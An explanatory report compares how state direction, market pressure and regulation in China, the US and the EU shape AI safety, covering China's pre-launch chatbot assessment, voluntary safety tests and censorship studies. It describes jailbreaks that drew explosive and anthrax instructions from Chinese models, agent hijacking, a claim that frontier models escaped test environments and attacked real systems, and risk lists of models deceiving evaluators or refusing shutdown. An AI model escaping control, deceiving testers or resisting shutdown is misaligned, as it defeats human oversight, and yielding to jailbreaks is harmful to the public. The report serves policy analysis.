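# Whether state control, market incentives and regulation produce different AI safety and quality outcomes

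## State direction, market incentives and regulation, and the outcomes compared

Artificial intelligence developers are the companies and laboratories that train AI models and turn them into products. They choose what to train a model to do, when to release it, who may use it and what protections to add. Governments, customers, investors, regulators and courts influence those choices through state direction, market incentives and regulation. China, the United States and the European Union each use all three, but commentators often associate China with state direction, the United States with the market and the European Union with the law, and argue on that basis about which will produce the safest or the most capable AI. "Safe" and "capable" each cover several results, which do not improve or worsen together.

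### How each pressure reaches a decision

State direction means a government's use of approval, funding, purchasing or political pressure to steer what developers build and release. For example, on 12 June 2026 the US government sent the American company Anthropic an export-control directive covering Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two of its frontier models (general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time). The directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using them. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer to be sure of complying. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company believed that officials had learned of a jailbreak, an input written to make a model give help that its developer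 trained it to refuse.

About three weeks later, the Commerce Department lifted the controls, which had interrupted Anthropic's release. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that, as conditions, Anthropic agreed to find and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. OpenAI, a rival American developer, had meanwhile delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 and offered it only to vetted partners, in response to a government request rather than an order.

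Although export controls are law, the June directive was not a regulatory constraint, because it concerned two named models from one company. Regulatory constraint means legal duties that apply generally and are enforced by an authority or a court. Anthropic objected to the directive on similar grounds. It accepted that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

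China's labelling rules of September 2025 are regulation in this sense. They require both explicit and implicit labels on AI-generated content so that people can recognise and trace it, as Xiaotong Sun explains in *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* (University of Turku, 2026). Any company that offers an image generator in China has to build in the labels. Regulation can also determine whether a product is released at all. Sun records that EU lawmakers moved to amend the AI Act, the Union's general law on AI, to ban AI-generated intimate imagery of people who have not consented.

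Market incentives are the gains and losses that a developer's choices bring from customers, investors, rivals and reputation. The same Anthropic statement says that the company keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to catch and study jailbreaks, a policy that "carries real costs for us with customers". Many users had also complained that the model's safeguards were too broad. Anthropic kept the protection despite this market pressure. Demand can also favor protections, as when a buyer such as a bank will not accept a model that leaks its records.

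### Bradford's three models

The best-known version of the country-by-country division comes from *Digital Empires*, by the Columbia law professor Anu Bradford (2024), which covers regulation of the whole digital economy. Bradford calls the American model market-driven. It protects free speech, the free internet and the incentive to innovate, with government expected to step in mainly for national security. In the state-driven Chinese model, the government seeks technological dominance while keeping social harmony and control over what citizens communicate, and private technology companies carry out part of that control for it. The European model is rights-driven, based on the view that government must steer the digital economy to protect fundamental rights, democratic structures and a fair marketplace.

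Bradford writes that each model "ultimately maintains aspects of each", so they are not pure types. They describe how governments regulate and what they fall back on when they face a hard trade-off. Most of the material concerns platforms, speech and privacy. The typology was not designed to assess whether one model yields AI that is harder to misuse or makes fewer mistakes.

Critics have mostly objected that each category is itself a mixture. China's leading AI developers are largely private firms, and *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) describes a system that looks centrally controlled but relies in practice on local innovation, provincial competition and very competitive markets. Mid-level officials, academics, companies and think tanks all help to shape the rules. CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from a Brussels research centre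 that had support or input from Amazon and Microsoft among others, gives the state more weight. In its account, Beijing welcomes markets where they perform better but treats private firms as instruments of a plan. The two accounts can be reconciled, because companies can compete hard over products and prices while the government keeps the power to overrule any of them.

The market category fits the United States even less well. In *The Geopolitics of Digital Regulation*, a review of Bradford's book, Aziz Huq (2025) points to decades of military and research funding behind Silicon Valley and to the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which authorised about $39 billion in incentives for making semiconductors. Huq treats such subsidies as state intervention in the market. Brian Chen (2026), in *The Big AI State*, adds that the Trump administration reduces the financial risk of building data centres,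 opens foreign markets for American AI infrastructure and takes equity stakes in key suppliers.

The US government also pressures individual suppliers. ECAEF's *The battle for AI sovereignty* recounts that in February 2026 the Secretary of War moved to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a contract negotiation. The company had refused to let the military use its Claude model for autonomous lethal weapons or mass surveillance. By July, according to Kerry (2026) in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, the administration had gone within weeks from opposing any AI regulation, to voluntary review of new models, to effectively shutting down the most advanced ones. Bradford's national-security exception covers some of this on paper, but it is a very broad exception if it determines whether the country's leading models are on sale.

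The United States also has AI laws, although Congress has passed no comprehensive statute. Nearly 40 states pursued AI legislation in 2025, according to Sun in the University of Turku series, and California's SB 53 requires large developers to mitigate risks. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to reject a proposed ten-year freeze on state AI laws. The White House has since tried to override state laws by executive order, so American developers face federal and state governments with different aims.

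European developers answer to investors as well as regulators. Chun and colleagues note that President Macron of France openly lobbied for exemptions from the AI Act for open-source providers such as the French company Mistral. In an interview with the Capgemini Research Institute (2026), Bradford argued that Europe needs deeper capital markets so that innovators can find growth funding. Huq treats the whole European project as market-building from its first treaties, with rights added later. He also warns against judging a law's strength by its text. Five years after the EU's data protection regulation took effect, national authorities had not yet decided about 85% of the complaints filed with them.

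Huq concedes that Bradford's typology claims only central tendencies, but observes that such a claim is hard to test because its defender can dismiss almost any counterexample as an exception. He finds the state-driven label the most persuasive of the three because Beijing so often uses digital tools for political control over the whole population. This is good evidence about surveillance, but much weaker evidence about whether Chinese models resist misuse.

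CERRE considers Bradford's book already dated and replaces the three types with two scales, one for how much control the state exerts and one for how concentrated private power is. China scores high on control, with private firms subordinate to the state. The AI Act pushes the EU towards strong control through regulation of powerful companies that remain separate from the state. US federal policy moved closer to the Chinese position in 2025 and 2026, and an advantage of the scales is that they can show such shifts. But they give each jurisdiction only one position, and a developer's decision may depend on a pressure that a national average hides. It is therefore safer to ask which pressure acted on a given decision than which country the developer comes from.

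### Safety, quality and pace

The results need the same separation as the pressures. The table sets out the outcomes that matter for comparing AI systems.

| Outcome | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| **Safety** | |
| Resistance to misuse | How hard it is to get harmful help from a model, for instance with a jailbreak |
| Security of agents | How well an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, withstands agent hijacking: malicious instructions hidden in material it reads, which turn it against its user |
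| Loss of control | How likely it is that people can no longer reliably steer, correct or shut down a system |
| Harm in use | Injury or loss during ordinary use, such as bad medical advice or a car crash |
| **Quality** | |
| Capability | How difficult a task the system can do at all |
| Reliability | How consistently it does the tasks it is able to do |
| Accuracy | How often what it produces is correct |
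| **Pace** | |
| Development | How soon a developer reaches a given level of performance |
| Availability | How soon people can use the result, and which people |

Researchers often express the pace of development as a capability lag, the time between one group's model reaching a level of performance and another group's model matching it.

A system can do well on one row and badly on the next because the rows have different causes. Improving a single skill can also raise quality and make misuse more dangerous at the same time. By Anthropic's account, the jailbreak behind the June directive consisted essentially of asking the model to read a specific codebase and fix its flaws. Defenders do this every day, and attackers could use the same list of flaws. A filter broad enough to stop attackers will also turn away some defenders, which is roughly what Fable's users were complaining about.

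A model can also be safe in one way and unsafe in another. A model that carries out every instruction from its operator is easy to steer, but this also makes it easy to misuse. Chinese policy calls for developers to align AI with "core socialist values", but a model that avoids forbidden political topics may still follow a malicious instruction hidden in a web page. Developing a capable model also doesn't ensure that people can use it. On 13 June, Fable 5 was as capable as it had been the day before, but nobody outside Anthropic could use it.

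Company policies and laws are a further step removed from these outcomes. Several developers publish safety frameworks, which set out how they will test for dangerous capabilities and how they will act on the results. Like a statute, a framework is evidence of intent but does not show how a model behaves under attack.

### Open weights and the limits of comparison

How a developer releases a model affects nearly every row of the table. A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts and determine what the model produces. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can download this "open-weight" model and run it without the developer's supervision. If the developer keeps them private, users reach the model through the developer's servers, where the developer can add provider-side safeguards, which are filters and monitoring that downloaded weights don't include.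 Downloaded weights do retain the refusals that the developer trained into the model, but anyone who has the weights can try to train those refusals out.

Anthropic's safeguards for Fable 5 depend heavily on the model running on the company's own servers. The company doubts that any developer can yet make a model immune to jailbreaks, so it tries to make broad ones difficult and monitors usage to shut down successful attacks quickly. It could not monitor a copy on someone else's computer. The June directive also depended on Anthropic's control of the servers, because the company could comply by cutting off access, whereas no government can recall weights that thousands of people have already downloaded. Open-weight models also have benefits, since users can inspect them, adapt them and keep them running whatever the developer or a foreign government decides.

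The choice between open and closed release also differs somewhat by country. China's AI+ Initiative of 2025, a State Council policy for spreading AI through the economy, repeats an official preference for an open-source ecosystem. CERRE reads this as a sign that Beijing cares more about diffusion than about building global champions, but adds that China may instead favour openness because it lacks such champions. Either way, a test that compares an open Chinese model with a closed American one can't separate the effect of the country from the effect of the form of release.

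The form of release is a confounder here, meaning a factor that differs between the things compared and could itself explain the difference in outcome. Money, access to advanced chips and the habits of individual companies also confound every comparison between these jurisdictions. The same problem arises in the argument over Europe's technology gap. Industry critics blame strict rules for the shortage of large European technology companies. Bradford (2024), in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, attributes the American lead to more basic features of the American legal and technological system, naming easier scaling, deeper capital markets, bankruptcy law, immigration policy and flexible labour markets. These differences make it unsafe to attribute the whole gap to regulation, though regulation may still contribute to it.

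Industry can also influence policy. In the second part of the University of Turku series, Sun connects the EU's recent moves to simplify its rules with the many small firms and startups in its AI sector, and connects light US regulation partly with lobbying by Silicon Valley. If companies help choose their own rules, a match between a country's rules and its products does not show which produced the other. Comparing companies that face the same government, or the months before and after a rule changes in one country, avoids part of this problem.

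## Government approval and content control before launch

In China, a company must satisfy officials about how a public chatbot behaves before launching it. This is regulation, because the duties apply to every provider of such a service, but it is also a means of state direction, because the regulator judges each application. Companies had completed the procedure for 1,245 services by 31 October 2026, according to *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice from the country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC).

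### One chatbot's route to launch

A Chinese company that has trained its own general-purpose chatbot must first file the algorithm with the CAC. Rules of March 2022 on recommendation algorithms introduced this duty, and rules of January 2023 extended it to "deep synthesis", meaning AI-generated text, sound and images. According to the lawyers 解, 任 and 周 (2026) in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, both apply to services with "public opinion properties or social mobilisation capabilities". The phrase is vague, but in practice it covers a chatbot that anyone can use.

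The next step is a security assessment, required by Article 17 of the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023, according to Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers*. Article 17 contains no pass marks. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, set them in early 2024 in a document called TC260-003. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes this document as the yardstick for the Article 17 assessment. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard numbered GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. It largely replicates TC260-003 but has a higher status, according to ChinaTalk's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*.

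The company can run the assessment itself or hire a testing firm. It begins with the training data and excludes any source with more than 5% illegal or harmful content. It then builds a library of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords and asks the chatbot questions.

| Question bank | Minimum size | Questions sampled | Pass mark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General safety questions | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable answers |
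| Questions the chatbot should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions it should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The chatbot must refuse at least 285 of 300 forbidden questions and no more than 15 of 300 permitted ones. The permitted questions include some on China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a company can't pass by blocking everything that sounds political. The refusal figures and the size of the keyword library come from a guide by the compliance firm Tech Jacks Solutions. The sample of 1,000 and its 90% pass mark come from TC260-003, which was translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

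The company submits its results through the local cyberspace office. The China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, points out that a model has to pass the CAC's standards before the company can legally launch it, although the Chinese name for this step, 备案 ("filing"), suggests a mere notification. A company that builds an app on someone else's filed model only has to register the app locally.

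At launch, the product must display the name and filing number of the model it uses, and its output must carry the AI labels that China has required since September 2025. The company must update its question bank at least once a month. The Interim Measures also let regulators inspect the service and demand an account of its training data and algorithm. In February 2026, regulators cracked down on false information spread without AI labels, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026).

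The number of approved services has grown quickly. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) put the totals at the end of 2025 at 748 filed services and 435 registered apps. Ten months later the totals were 1,245 and 955, an increase of 497 filed services, compared with 446 in the whole of 2025. Foreign companies go through the procedure too. A headline listed with Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026) reports that Apple completed a filing to extend Apple Intelligence to tablets and laptops. The procedure clearly doesn't keep large numbers of products off the market, but its strictness is harder to judge because the CAC's notices count only completed filings.

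### What the assessment measures and omits

The general question bank must cover 31 risks in five groups. The first group is content that violates "core socialist values", including subversion, threats to national unity, terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence and obscenity. The other four are discrimination, commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, violations of personal rights such as privacy, and inaccurate answers in services where accuracy matters most, such as medical advice.

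Many of these would appear on a safety list anywhere, but some of the political ones would not. The China Media Project examined sample questions that a body involved in drafting the standard had helped write, and that their sellers marketed as a supplement. In those questions, advocacy of human rights can be a threat to state power, Taiwan's democratisation counts as "undermining national unity", and academic research or public art can count as terrorism and extremism.

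None of the 31 headings is about help with biological weapons, malicious software or loss of control, though a question about explosives could fall under terrorism or violence. A company can pass without measuring how much its model would help a trained biologist, whether the model can break into a network, or whether it deceives its testers. *AI Safety in China #21*, a newsletter from the Beijing AI safety company Concordia AI, concluded that the 2025 national standards focused on current harms rather than emerging frontier risks. Zhang Linghan, who directs an AI governance institute at China University of Political Science and Law, said in an interview summarised by the newsletter ChinAI that China does not require regular red-teaming of frontier models, meaning deliberate attempts to make them misbehave. Oversight depends mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and on "timely reporting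 to the government".

The test's scoring also suits some risks better than others. A chatbot can give 100 unacceptable answers in a sample of 1,000 and still pass. That rate may be tolerable for rude or biased remarks, but even one accurate answer about biological weapons could be too many.

The Chinese word 安全 adds to the confusion about what the assessment is for. It means both "safety" and "security", as CSET's translators note, and officials use it when discussing political stability as well as technical failure. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a pledge on AI 安全 that included testing for dangerous behaviour. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, saw a "strong similarity" between the pledge and Western thinking about catastrophic risks. The China Media Project replied that ten of the 17 had also contributed to the new content standards, and that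 the pledge probably used the word in the same political sense as those standards. Both readings can be right, because a company can worry about runaway AI and still spend most of its compliance budget on meeting political requirements.

### The regulator's statements of September 2026

On 1 September 2026 the CAC described the danger much more broadly. Wang Lihong, deputy head of its cybersecurity coordination bureau, named five kinds of risk, which Guangming Online's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026) reports. One was "extreme loss of control". Wang cited recent cases in which frontier models under safety evaluation had escaped their test environments and attacked real systems. Another was the spread of agents with system-level permissions, which attackers can use to spy or to get into a network.

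Wang also warned that AI lowers the barrier to work in biology and genetics, but treated this as a threat to research ethics and did not mention weapons. The fifth risk was "technological hegemony", which included export controls and what Wang described as false test reports that certain countries use to smear other nations' models. Foreign findings that Chinese models are easy to misuse may therefore reach an official who already regards them as hostile.

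TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) two weeks later. The committee drafted it with research institutes and companies under the CAC's guidance, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). One of the framework's five principles is keeping AI under human control. Its risk list covers models that acquire permissions without authorisation, hide their abilities, deceive evaluators or refuse to shut down. It also covers agents that launch cyberattacks nobody requested in order to achieve a legitimate goal. The preface also raises the possibility that self-improving AI could escape human control.

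The framework lists removable safeguards as a weakness of open models, but it also criticises closed models because their safety mechanisms are hard for outsiders to audit. Promoting innovation remains its "first priority", and risk prevention is its starting point for regulation.

Much of this continued earlier work. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that version 2.0 of the framework, published a year before, addressed concerns about open-source misuse and loss of control. The main addition in 3.0 is its attention to agents and robots, according to Wen Yuheng, a law scholar interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). Wen said the framework is not mandatory, although regulators may use it as a benchmark.

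| Instrument | Force | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interim Measures (2023) | Binding | Security assessment, algorithm filing, inspection |
| Labelling standard GB 45438-2025 | Mandatory | Visible labels and hidden metadata |
| Content standard GB/T 45654-2025 | Recommended, but the basis of the assessment | The 31 risks, question banks, training data |
| Framework 3.0 (2026) | Not binding | Agents, cyberattack, loss of control, open models |
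| CAICT tests | Voluntary | Varies from round to round |

The content standard's code marks it as a recommendation, but a company that ignores it has little chance of completing a filing. Parts of Framework 3.0 could also become mandatory in practice if TC260 turns them into standards and the CAC starts to ask for the results. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that TC260 created a working group for AI safety in March 2026, and agent safety is among the committee's priorities for the year.

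New law looks less likely in the short run. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* found that an AI clause in the revised Cybersecurity Law created no new binding duties for developers. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the CAC now keeps its influence through yearly framework updates instead of new binding rules. Yicai's *如何评估人工智能可能被用于制造生物武器等风险？* (2026) records that when a reporter asked about AI and biological weapons on 15 September 2026, the Foreign Ministry cited the framework published the day before and gave no specific safeguard. So for now, the test that companies have to pass mostly leaves out the dangers that Chinese officials describe most gravely.

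### CAICT's voluntary tests

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, fills some of the gap. It tests models that companies register, issues certificates and publishes results, usually without saying which model got which score.

The scope of CAICT's benchmark has changed a good deal since its launch in April 2024, when the topics included a model's "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity". ChinAI noted that by the first quarter of 2025 CAICT was publishing only hallucination results. All 15 models tested invented facts more than 10% of the time. In July 2025 CAICT published security ratings for 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. It rated two as high risk, nine as medium risk, three as low risk and one as "controllable", the best grade. It also reported that one Chinese reasoning model's rate of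 harmful output rose by 200% under attack.

The second version of the benchmark, released in February 2026, added deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. However, according to Concordia AI, the tests announced for the first half of 2026 covered only some of these topics, and CAICT had set no clear date for the rest.

In the first results of 2026, agents that run on phones and other devices rarely produced harmful text, but many failed to reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. An earlier round of tests by a major state-affiliated think tank showed that most coding models lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. The think tank acknowledged loss of control as a risk but gave it medium-to-low priority because it considered it unlikely in the near term.

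These tests are more useful than the filing statistics because they measure behaviour, and the results sometimes reflect badly on the industry. But the scores are anonymous, so customers cannot use them to avoid a high-risk model, and a company that expects to do badly may choose not to register.

### What political control does to answers and code

The content rules change what models produce. In one test, the China Media Project asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend Uyghur cultural preservation programmes. Zhipu's GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek-R1 named none and praised government policy instead, while Alibaba's Qwen3 recommended some, along with government-sponsored initiatives. The researchers reached DeepSeek-R1 through an outside provider, so a filter on DeepSeek's own servers can't explain its answer.

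In *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to Chinese and American models. DeepSeek refused 36% and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, compared with less than 3% for OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama. When the Chinese models did answer, their replies tended to be shorter and contained more errors. One reply described Liu Xiaobo, the dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist.

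The two main explanations for this pattern are that developers train models to avoid certain topics, or that the models learned from Chinese internet text that censors had already filtered. Pan and Xu asked their questions in both Chinese and English, and found a larger gap between Chinese and American models than between the two languages. This favours deliberate training but doesn't rule out a role for the data. The Liu Xiaobo answer is harder to classify, because a model trained on almost no text about someone may guess.

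Omissions are harder to spot than refusals because the user sees a fluent answer. Peiran Qiu, Siyi Zhou and Emilio Ferrara looked for them in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) by comparing DeepSeek's written reasoning with its final answers to 646 politically sensitive prompts. Material on government accountability and civic mobilisation often appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer, so the model had the information for at least those prompts. However, any model leaves some of its reasoning out of its answers. CAICT was concerned instead that sensitive content appeared in the reasoning at all. In a joint test with the Chinese company Ant Group, it found such content in 6% of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and called this a new kind of content security risk.

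In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike reported an experiment in which it gave DeepSeek-R1 ordinary programming tasks, sometimes adding a detail about who the software was for. Serious security flaws appeared in 19% of the programs when the request had no such detail, and in 27.2% when it mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. The model also refused about 45% of requests for software for Falun Gong, a religious movement that the Chinese government has banned. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded weights directly, so the effect came from the model and not from a filter around it.

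CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had taught the model to sabotage anyone. It suggested that training for political compliance had given certain words negative associations, which then affected unrelated work. If so, content control would reduce quality even for users who never asked a political question. But mentioning Tibet also makes a request unusual, and models often do worse on unusual requests. CrowdStrike had only the finished model, so it could not isolate the effect of the political training. That would require training two models that differ only in that training and giving both the same tasks.

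### The dispute over regulation and misuse

In late 2025 *Nature* published an opinion article, "China is leading the world in AI governance: other countries must engage". It argued that China's commitment to regulation made it well suited to lead international efforts, and that other governments should join the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed that July. According to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, many Chinese experts consider their own country's system fairly comprehensive and ask why the United States, without even a basic federal framework, presents itself as the leader on AI safety.

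In reply, Alex Colville of the China Media Project described a test in which a simple, well-known jailbreak got DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max to give instructions for making drugs, explosives and anthrax within minutes. OpenAI had closed the same loophole long before, and terminated the testers' accounts after a single attempt. Colville asked why a country so fixated on regulating AI should lag on such a basic safety problem.

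The *Nature* article described rules and Colville tested what models do, so the two don't strictly contradict each other. Colville's explanation is that Beijing wants AI for growth and international standing, companies and provinces put those political goals first, and the commitment to open-source models rules out some of the obvious fixes. Colville also quotes an official commentary saying that an earlier version of the safety framework would help win international trust and so lay "the foundation for Chinese AI to expand globally".

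A less political explanation is that developers optimise for what the approval process measures. If so, Chinese models should do well on the content in the question banks and badly on dangers outside them. Agents showed this pattern in CAICT's tests, producing little harmful text but resisting malicious tasks poorly. The weak safeguards in coding models are also consistent with this explanation, as is Geopolitechs' observation that people in the Chinese industry think mainly about practical matters such as filing requirements and content compliance.

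Colville's result fits less well. Instructions for explosives arguably belong under headings that the assessment does cover, and the question bank has to include every language that a service supports, so testing in English doesn't explain the result. An approved chatbot should have refused. The most likely reason it didn't is that the assessment covers roughly the right subject but tests it only with ordinary questions. A jailbreak disguises the request, and a model that refuses the plain version nearly every time can still answer the disguised one.

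Differences between companies are a bigger problem for the theory. By DeepSeek's own figures, jailbreaks succeeded against its model up to three times as often as against comparable models, which included Alibaba's and American ones. DeepSeek and Alibaba face the same regulator and the same pass marks, so some of the gap must come from the companies themselves. Open release can't explain all the results either, because Alibaba never published the weights of Qwen3-Max, and Colville tested DeepSeek on the company's own website, where its filters should have been running. The models date from 2025, and a few prompts cannot establish how often each one fails.

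The theory also fits companies outside China. An American company that cares about its reputation works hardest on the failures that journalists and customers notice, and giving instructions for making anthrax is among the most noticeable. The best test of the theory would be a change in the CAC's requirements. If the CAC adds malicious agent tasks to the assessment, and Chinese agents then get much better at refusing them while their other weaknesses persist, the evidence that developers optimise for the assessment will be much stronger.

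## State funding, procurement and political pressure on developers

China's approval procedure begins when a company has a product ready to launch. By then, officials may already have influenced the product, because the state can own part of the company, subsidise its computing power or be its largest customer. The state can do all of this without issuing a general rule, and a developer can in principle turn the money down. Governments can also threaten a supplier with lost sales, as the United States did with Anthropic in 2026.

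### Public capital and cheap computing

Much of the Chinese state's funding for AI companies comes through government guidance funds, which invest public money in line with industrial policy. ChinaTalk's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* reports that state investors have led some of the sector's largest funding rounds, and argues that the terms of their investments now disproportionately influence what companies build.

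Stanford SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China* summarises a study of China's government venture capital funds by the economists Martin Beraja, Wenwei Peng, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman. The funds invested $912 billion over a decade, 23% of it in AI-related firms. They tended to back firms that had produced less software than those private investors chose. The government-backed firms then grew faster, and their software production had risen by 500% by 2023. That increase partly reflects their low starting point, and the privately backed firms still produced more software in total.

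Of the AI firms with both government and private investors, 71% received government money first. The economists believe that private investors treat a government investment as a good sign and follow it. The pattern may also arise because government funds are more willing to back companies early. It remains unclear whether the resulting innovation justifies the cost.

Cheap computing is the other main form of support. Several cities and provinces issue vouchers that reduce companies' computing bills. State-owned banks have begun to lend against a company's computing power and its use of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. These loans are typically several million yuan per borrower, according to Caixin Global (2026).

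In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party said that leading Chinese developers keep operating at a heavy loss with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing, while charging prices that American developers struggle to match. The committees regard this as a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent on Chinese models, and compare it with the earlier spread of Huawei's network equipment. They received classified briefings and requested documents from three American companies, Airbnb, DoorDash and the coding-tool developer Anysphere. Such documents are good evidence of why American businesses choose Chinese models, but much weaker evidence of what Chinese subsidies achieve.

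Chinese accounts confirm that the support exists but give a less favourable view of its results. The economist 盛 (2026) reports in *地方政府布局AI应避免“重投资、轻消费”* that local governments and their financing companies make up about 35% of the investors in computing centres, and that the average centre uses only about 30% of its computing capacity. Some projects started building before they had signed any customers, and some need continuing subsidies to stay open. 盛 thinks many local governments see AI infrastructure as a replacement for the property industry, although a centre with a thousand accelerator cards employs only a few dozen people.

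The Central Party School's newspaper, *Study Times*, similarly criticised local administrations on 25 November 2026 for acquiring land and buying chips without finding out what customers needed, according to Radar Digital's *China doubles AI investment to US$ 139 billion*. The newspaper put the share of racks in use at 71.4%, which is compatible with 盛's much lower figure because a rack full of servers can still be idle most of the time.

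The vouchers are also small. 盛 puts them at 100 million yuan (about $15 million) in Beijing and 129 million yuan in Shenzhen. The consultancy Rhodium expects China's largest technology companies to invest $139 billion in AI infrastructure in 2026. A voucher could keep a startup going, but vouchers can't explain much of the industry's growth. The House committees are probably right that state support helps developers survive losses, but the Chinese evidence suggests that much of the wider spending produces underused buildings instead of better or cheaper models.

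### Police contracts and facial recognition

The best evidence that government purchases speed up commercial AI comes from facial recognition and predates the current generation of models. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) studies contracts that Chinese government bodies awarded between 2013 and 2019. A company that supplies facial recognition to a police force can gain access to the force's surveillance video and use it, or an algorithm trained on it, to build products for shops and other private customers. But the contract also takes up engineers' time, so it could help or hinder commercial work overall.

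The economists compared only companies that had won a public security contract, because stronger companies win more contracts and comparing winners with other companies would be misleading. They called a contract "data-rich" if the agency's prefecture (a unit of local government below the province) had an above-median number of high-resolution cameras per person, and "data-scarce" if it had fewer. They counted each company's software releases in a government register before and after its first contract.

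The table shows how many more products the average company had released three years after that contract. The figures control for fixed differences between companies and for industry-wide trends.

| Intended customer | After a data-scarce contract | After a data-rich contract | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Private | 5.8 | 7.7 | 1.9 |
| Government | 5.6 | 8.5 | 2.9 |

The 1.9 extra commercial products are an increase of about 20% over the level before the contract. The extra government work evidently didn't crowd out commercial work.

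Companies with data-rich contracts were older and better funded, and had already released more software. The economists found no difference in trend before the contracts, though faster growth among these companies would have undermined the comparison. To check whether political connections explained the result, they excluded contracts with the Beijing and Shanghai governments, and then contracts in a company's home province. Neither exclusion changed the result much. The main weakness is that the number of cameras shows how much video a police force could offer, not how much a company received.

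The study counts software releases, so it can't show whether the software was safe. A product that often identifies the wrong person adds as much to the total as an accurate one. The economists found an increase in video-based products, which are technically harder to make, but they did not measure error rates, security or misuse. They say a full assessment would have to include harm to privacy and civil liberties, and warn that giving data to selected companies could discourage new competitors. The result may not apply to chatbots, which learn largely from text that companies can collect without the police.

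In *AI-tocracy*, some of the same economists (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) studied police use of facial recognition. They found that local unrest led governments to buy more of the technology, and that these purchases then suppressed later unrest. The technology worked well for the buyer, but better performance made it more dangerous to people who wanted to protest.

### Adoption targets and local rivalry

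The Chinese government also sets targets for how widely people and businesses use AI. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) calls for smart devices and AI agents to reach a penetration rate above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. It also asks ministries and provinces to support better models, shared datasets, computing power and open-source projects, including through state investment and procurement. It contains clauses on security, but its headline goals include no numerical target for accuracy or safety. An official could therefore meet the adoption target with widely used agents that often fail.

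Ministries and local governments turn these goals into their own targets. The manufacturing plan, translated in CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, sets a target of selecting 1,000 benchmark enterprises. As part of its plan for a "token economy", described in Xinhua's *China rolls out "token factories" to drive AI economy* (2026), Beijing will grade computing centres on throughput, the delay before a model's first token, energy efficiency and how often the system can reuse stored results. These criteria help operators run data centres cheaply but don't measure whether the models' answers are correct.

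Other places are competing for the same industry. Inner Mongolia has opened a platform for trading tokens, and Anhui encourages banks to offer token loans. *Backlash vs boom* (Frank Chen, 2026) describes a nationwide scramble for data centres in which towns and counties sometimes beat major cities. A 100 billion yuan computing park is planned for a barren island in Shatian, a small coastal town in Guangdong.

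This rivalry clearly speeds up construction and may also speed up adoption. The country's average daily token use had passed 500 trillion by June 2026, but demand for AI was growing quickly anyway, and nobody has separated the two effects. Token counts are also a poor measure of useful work, because an agent that needs ten attempts at a task uses more tokens than one that succeeds on the first.

Officials disagree, at least in public, about how well the central government controls the race. Xinhua's *China unfolds AI landscape with diversified local strengths* (2026) calls the result "locally tailored but nationally coordinated". 盛 finds duplicated projects and poor arrangements for sharing capacity between regions, and blames a habit of treating more projects as proof of official success. Global Times' *China requires robotics industry development to suit local conditions* (2026) reports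 that, later in August, a spokesperson for the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the central planning agency, warned against blind imitation and a "herd-like rush" in robotics. The warning suggests that coordination was not working well.

Sheng proposes suspending approval of new centres in regions where average use falls below 40%. This would reduce waste but still reward quantity. A similar rule for safety would tie part of a local government's funding to how its AI agents perform in tests such as CAICT's, in which many agents failed to reliably refuse malicious tasks.

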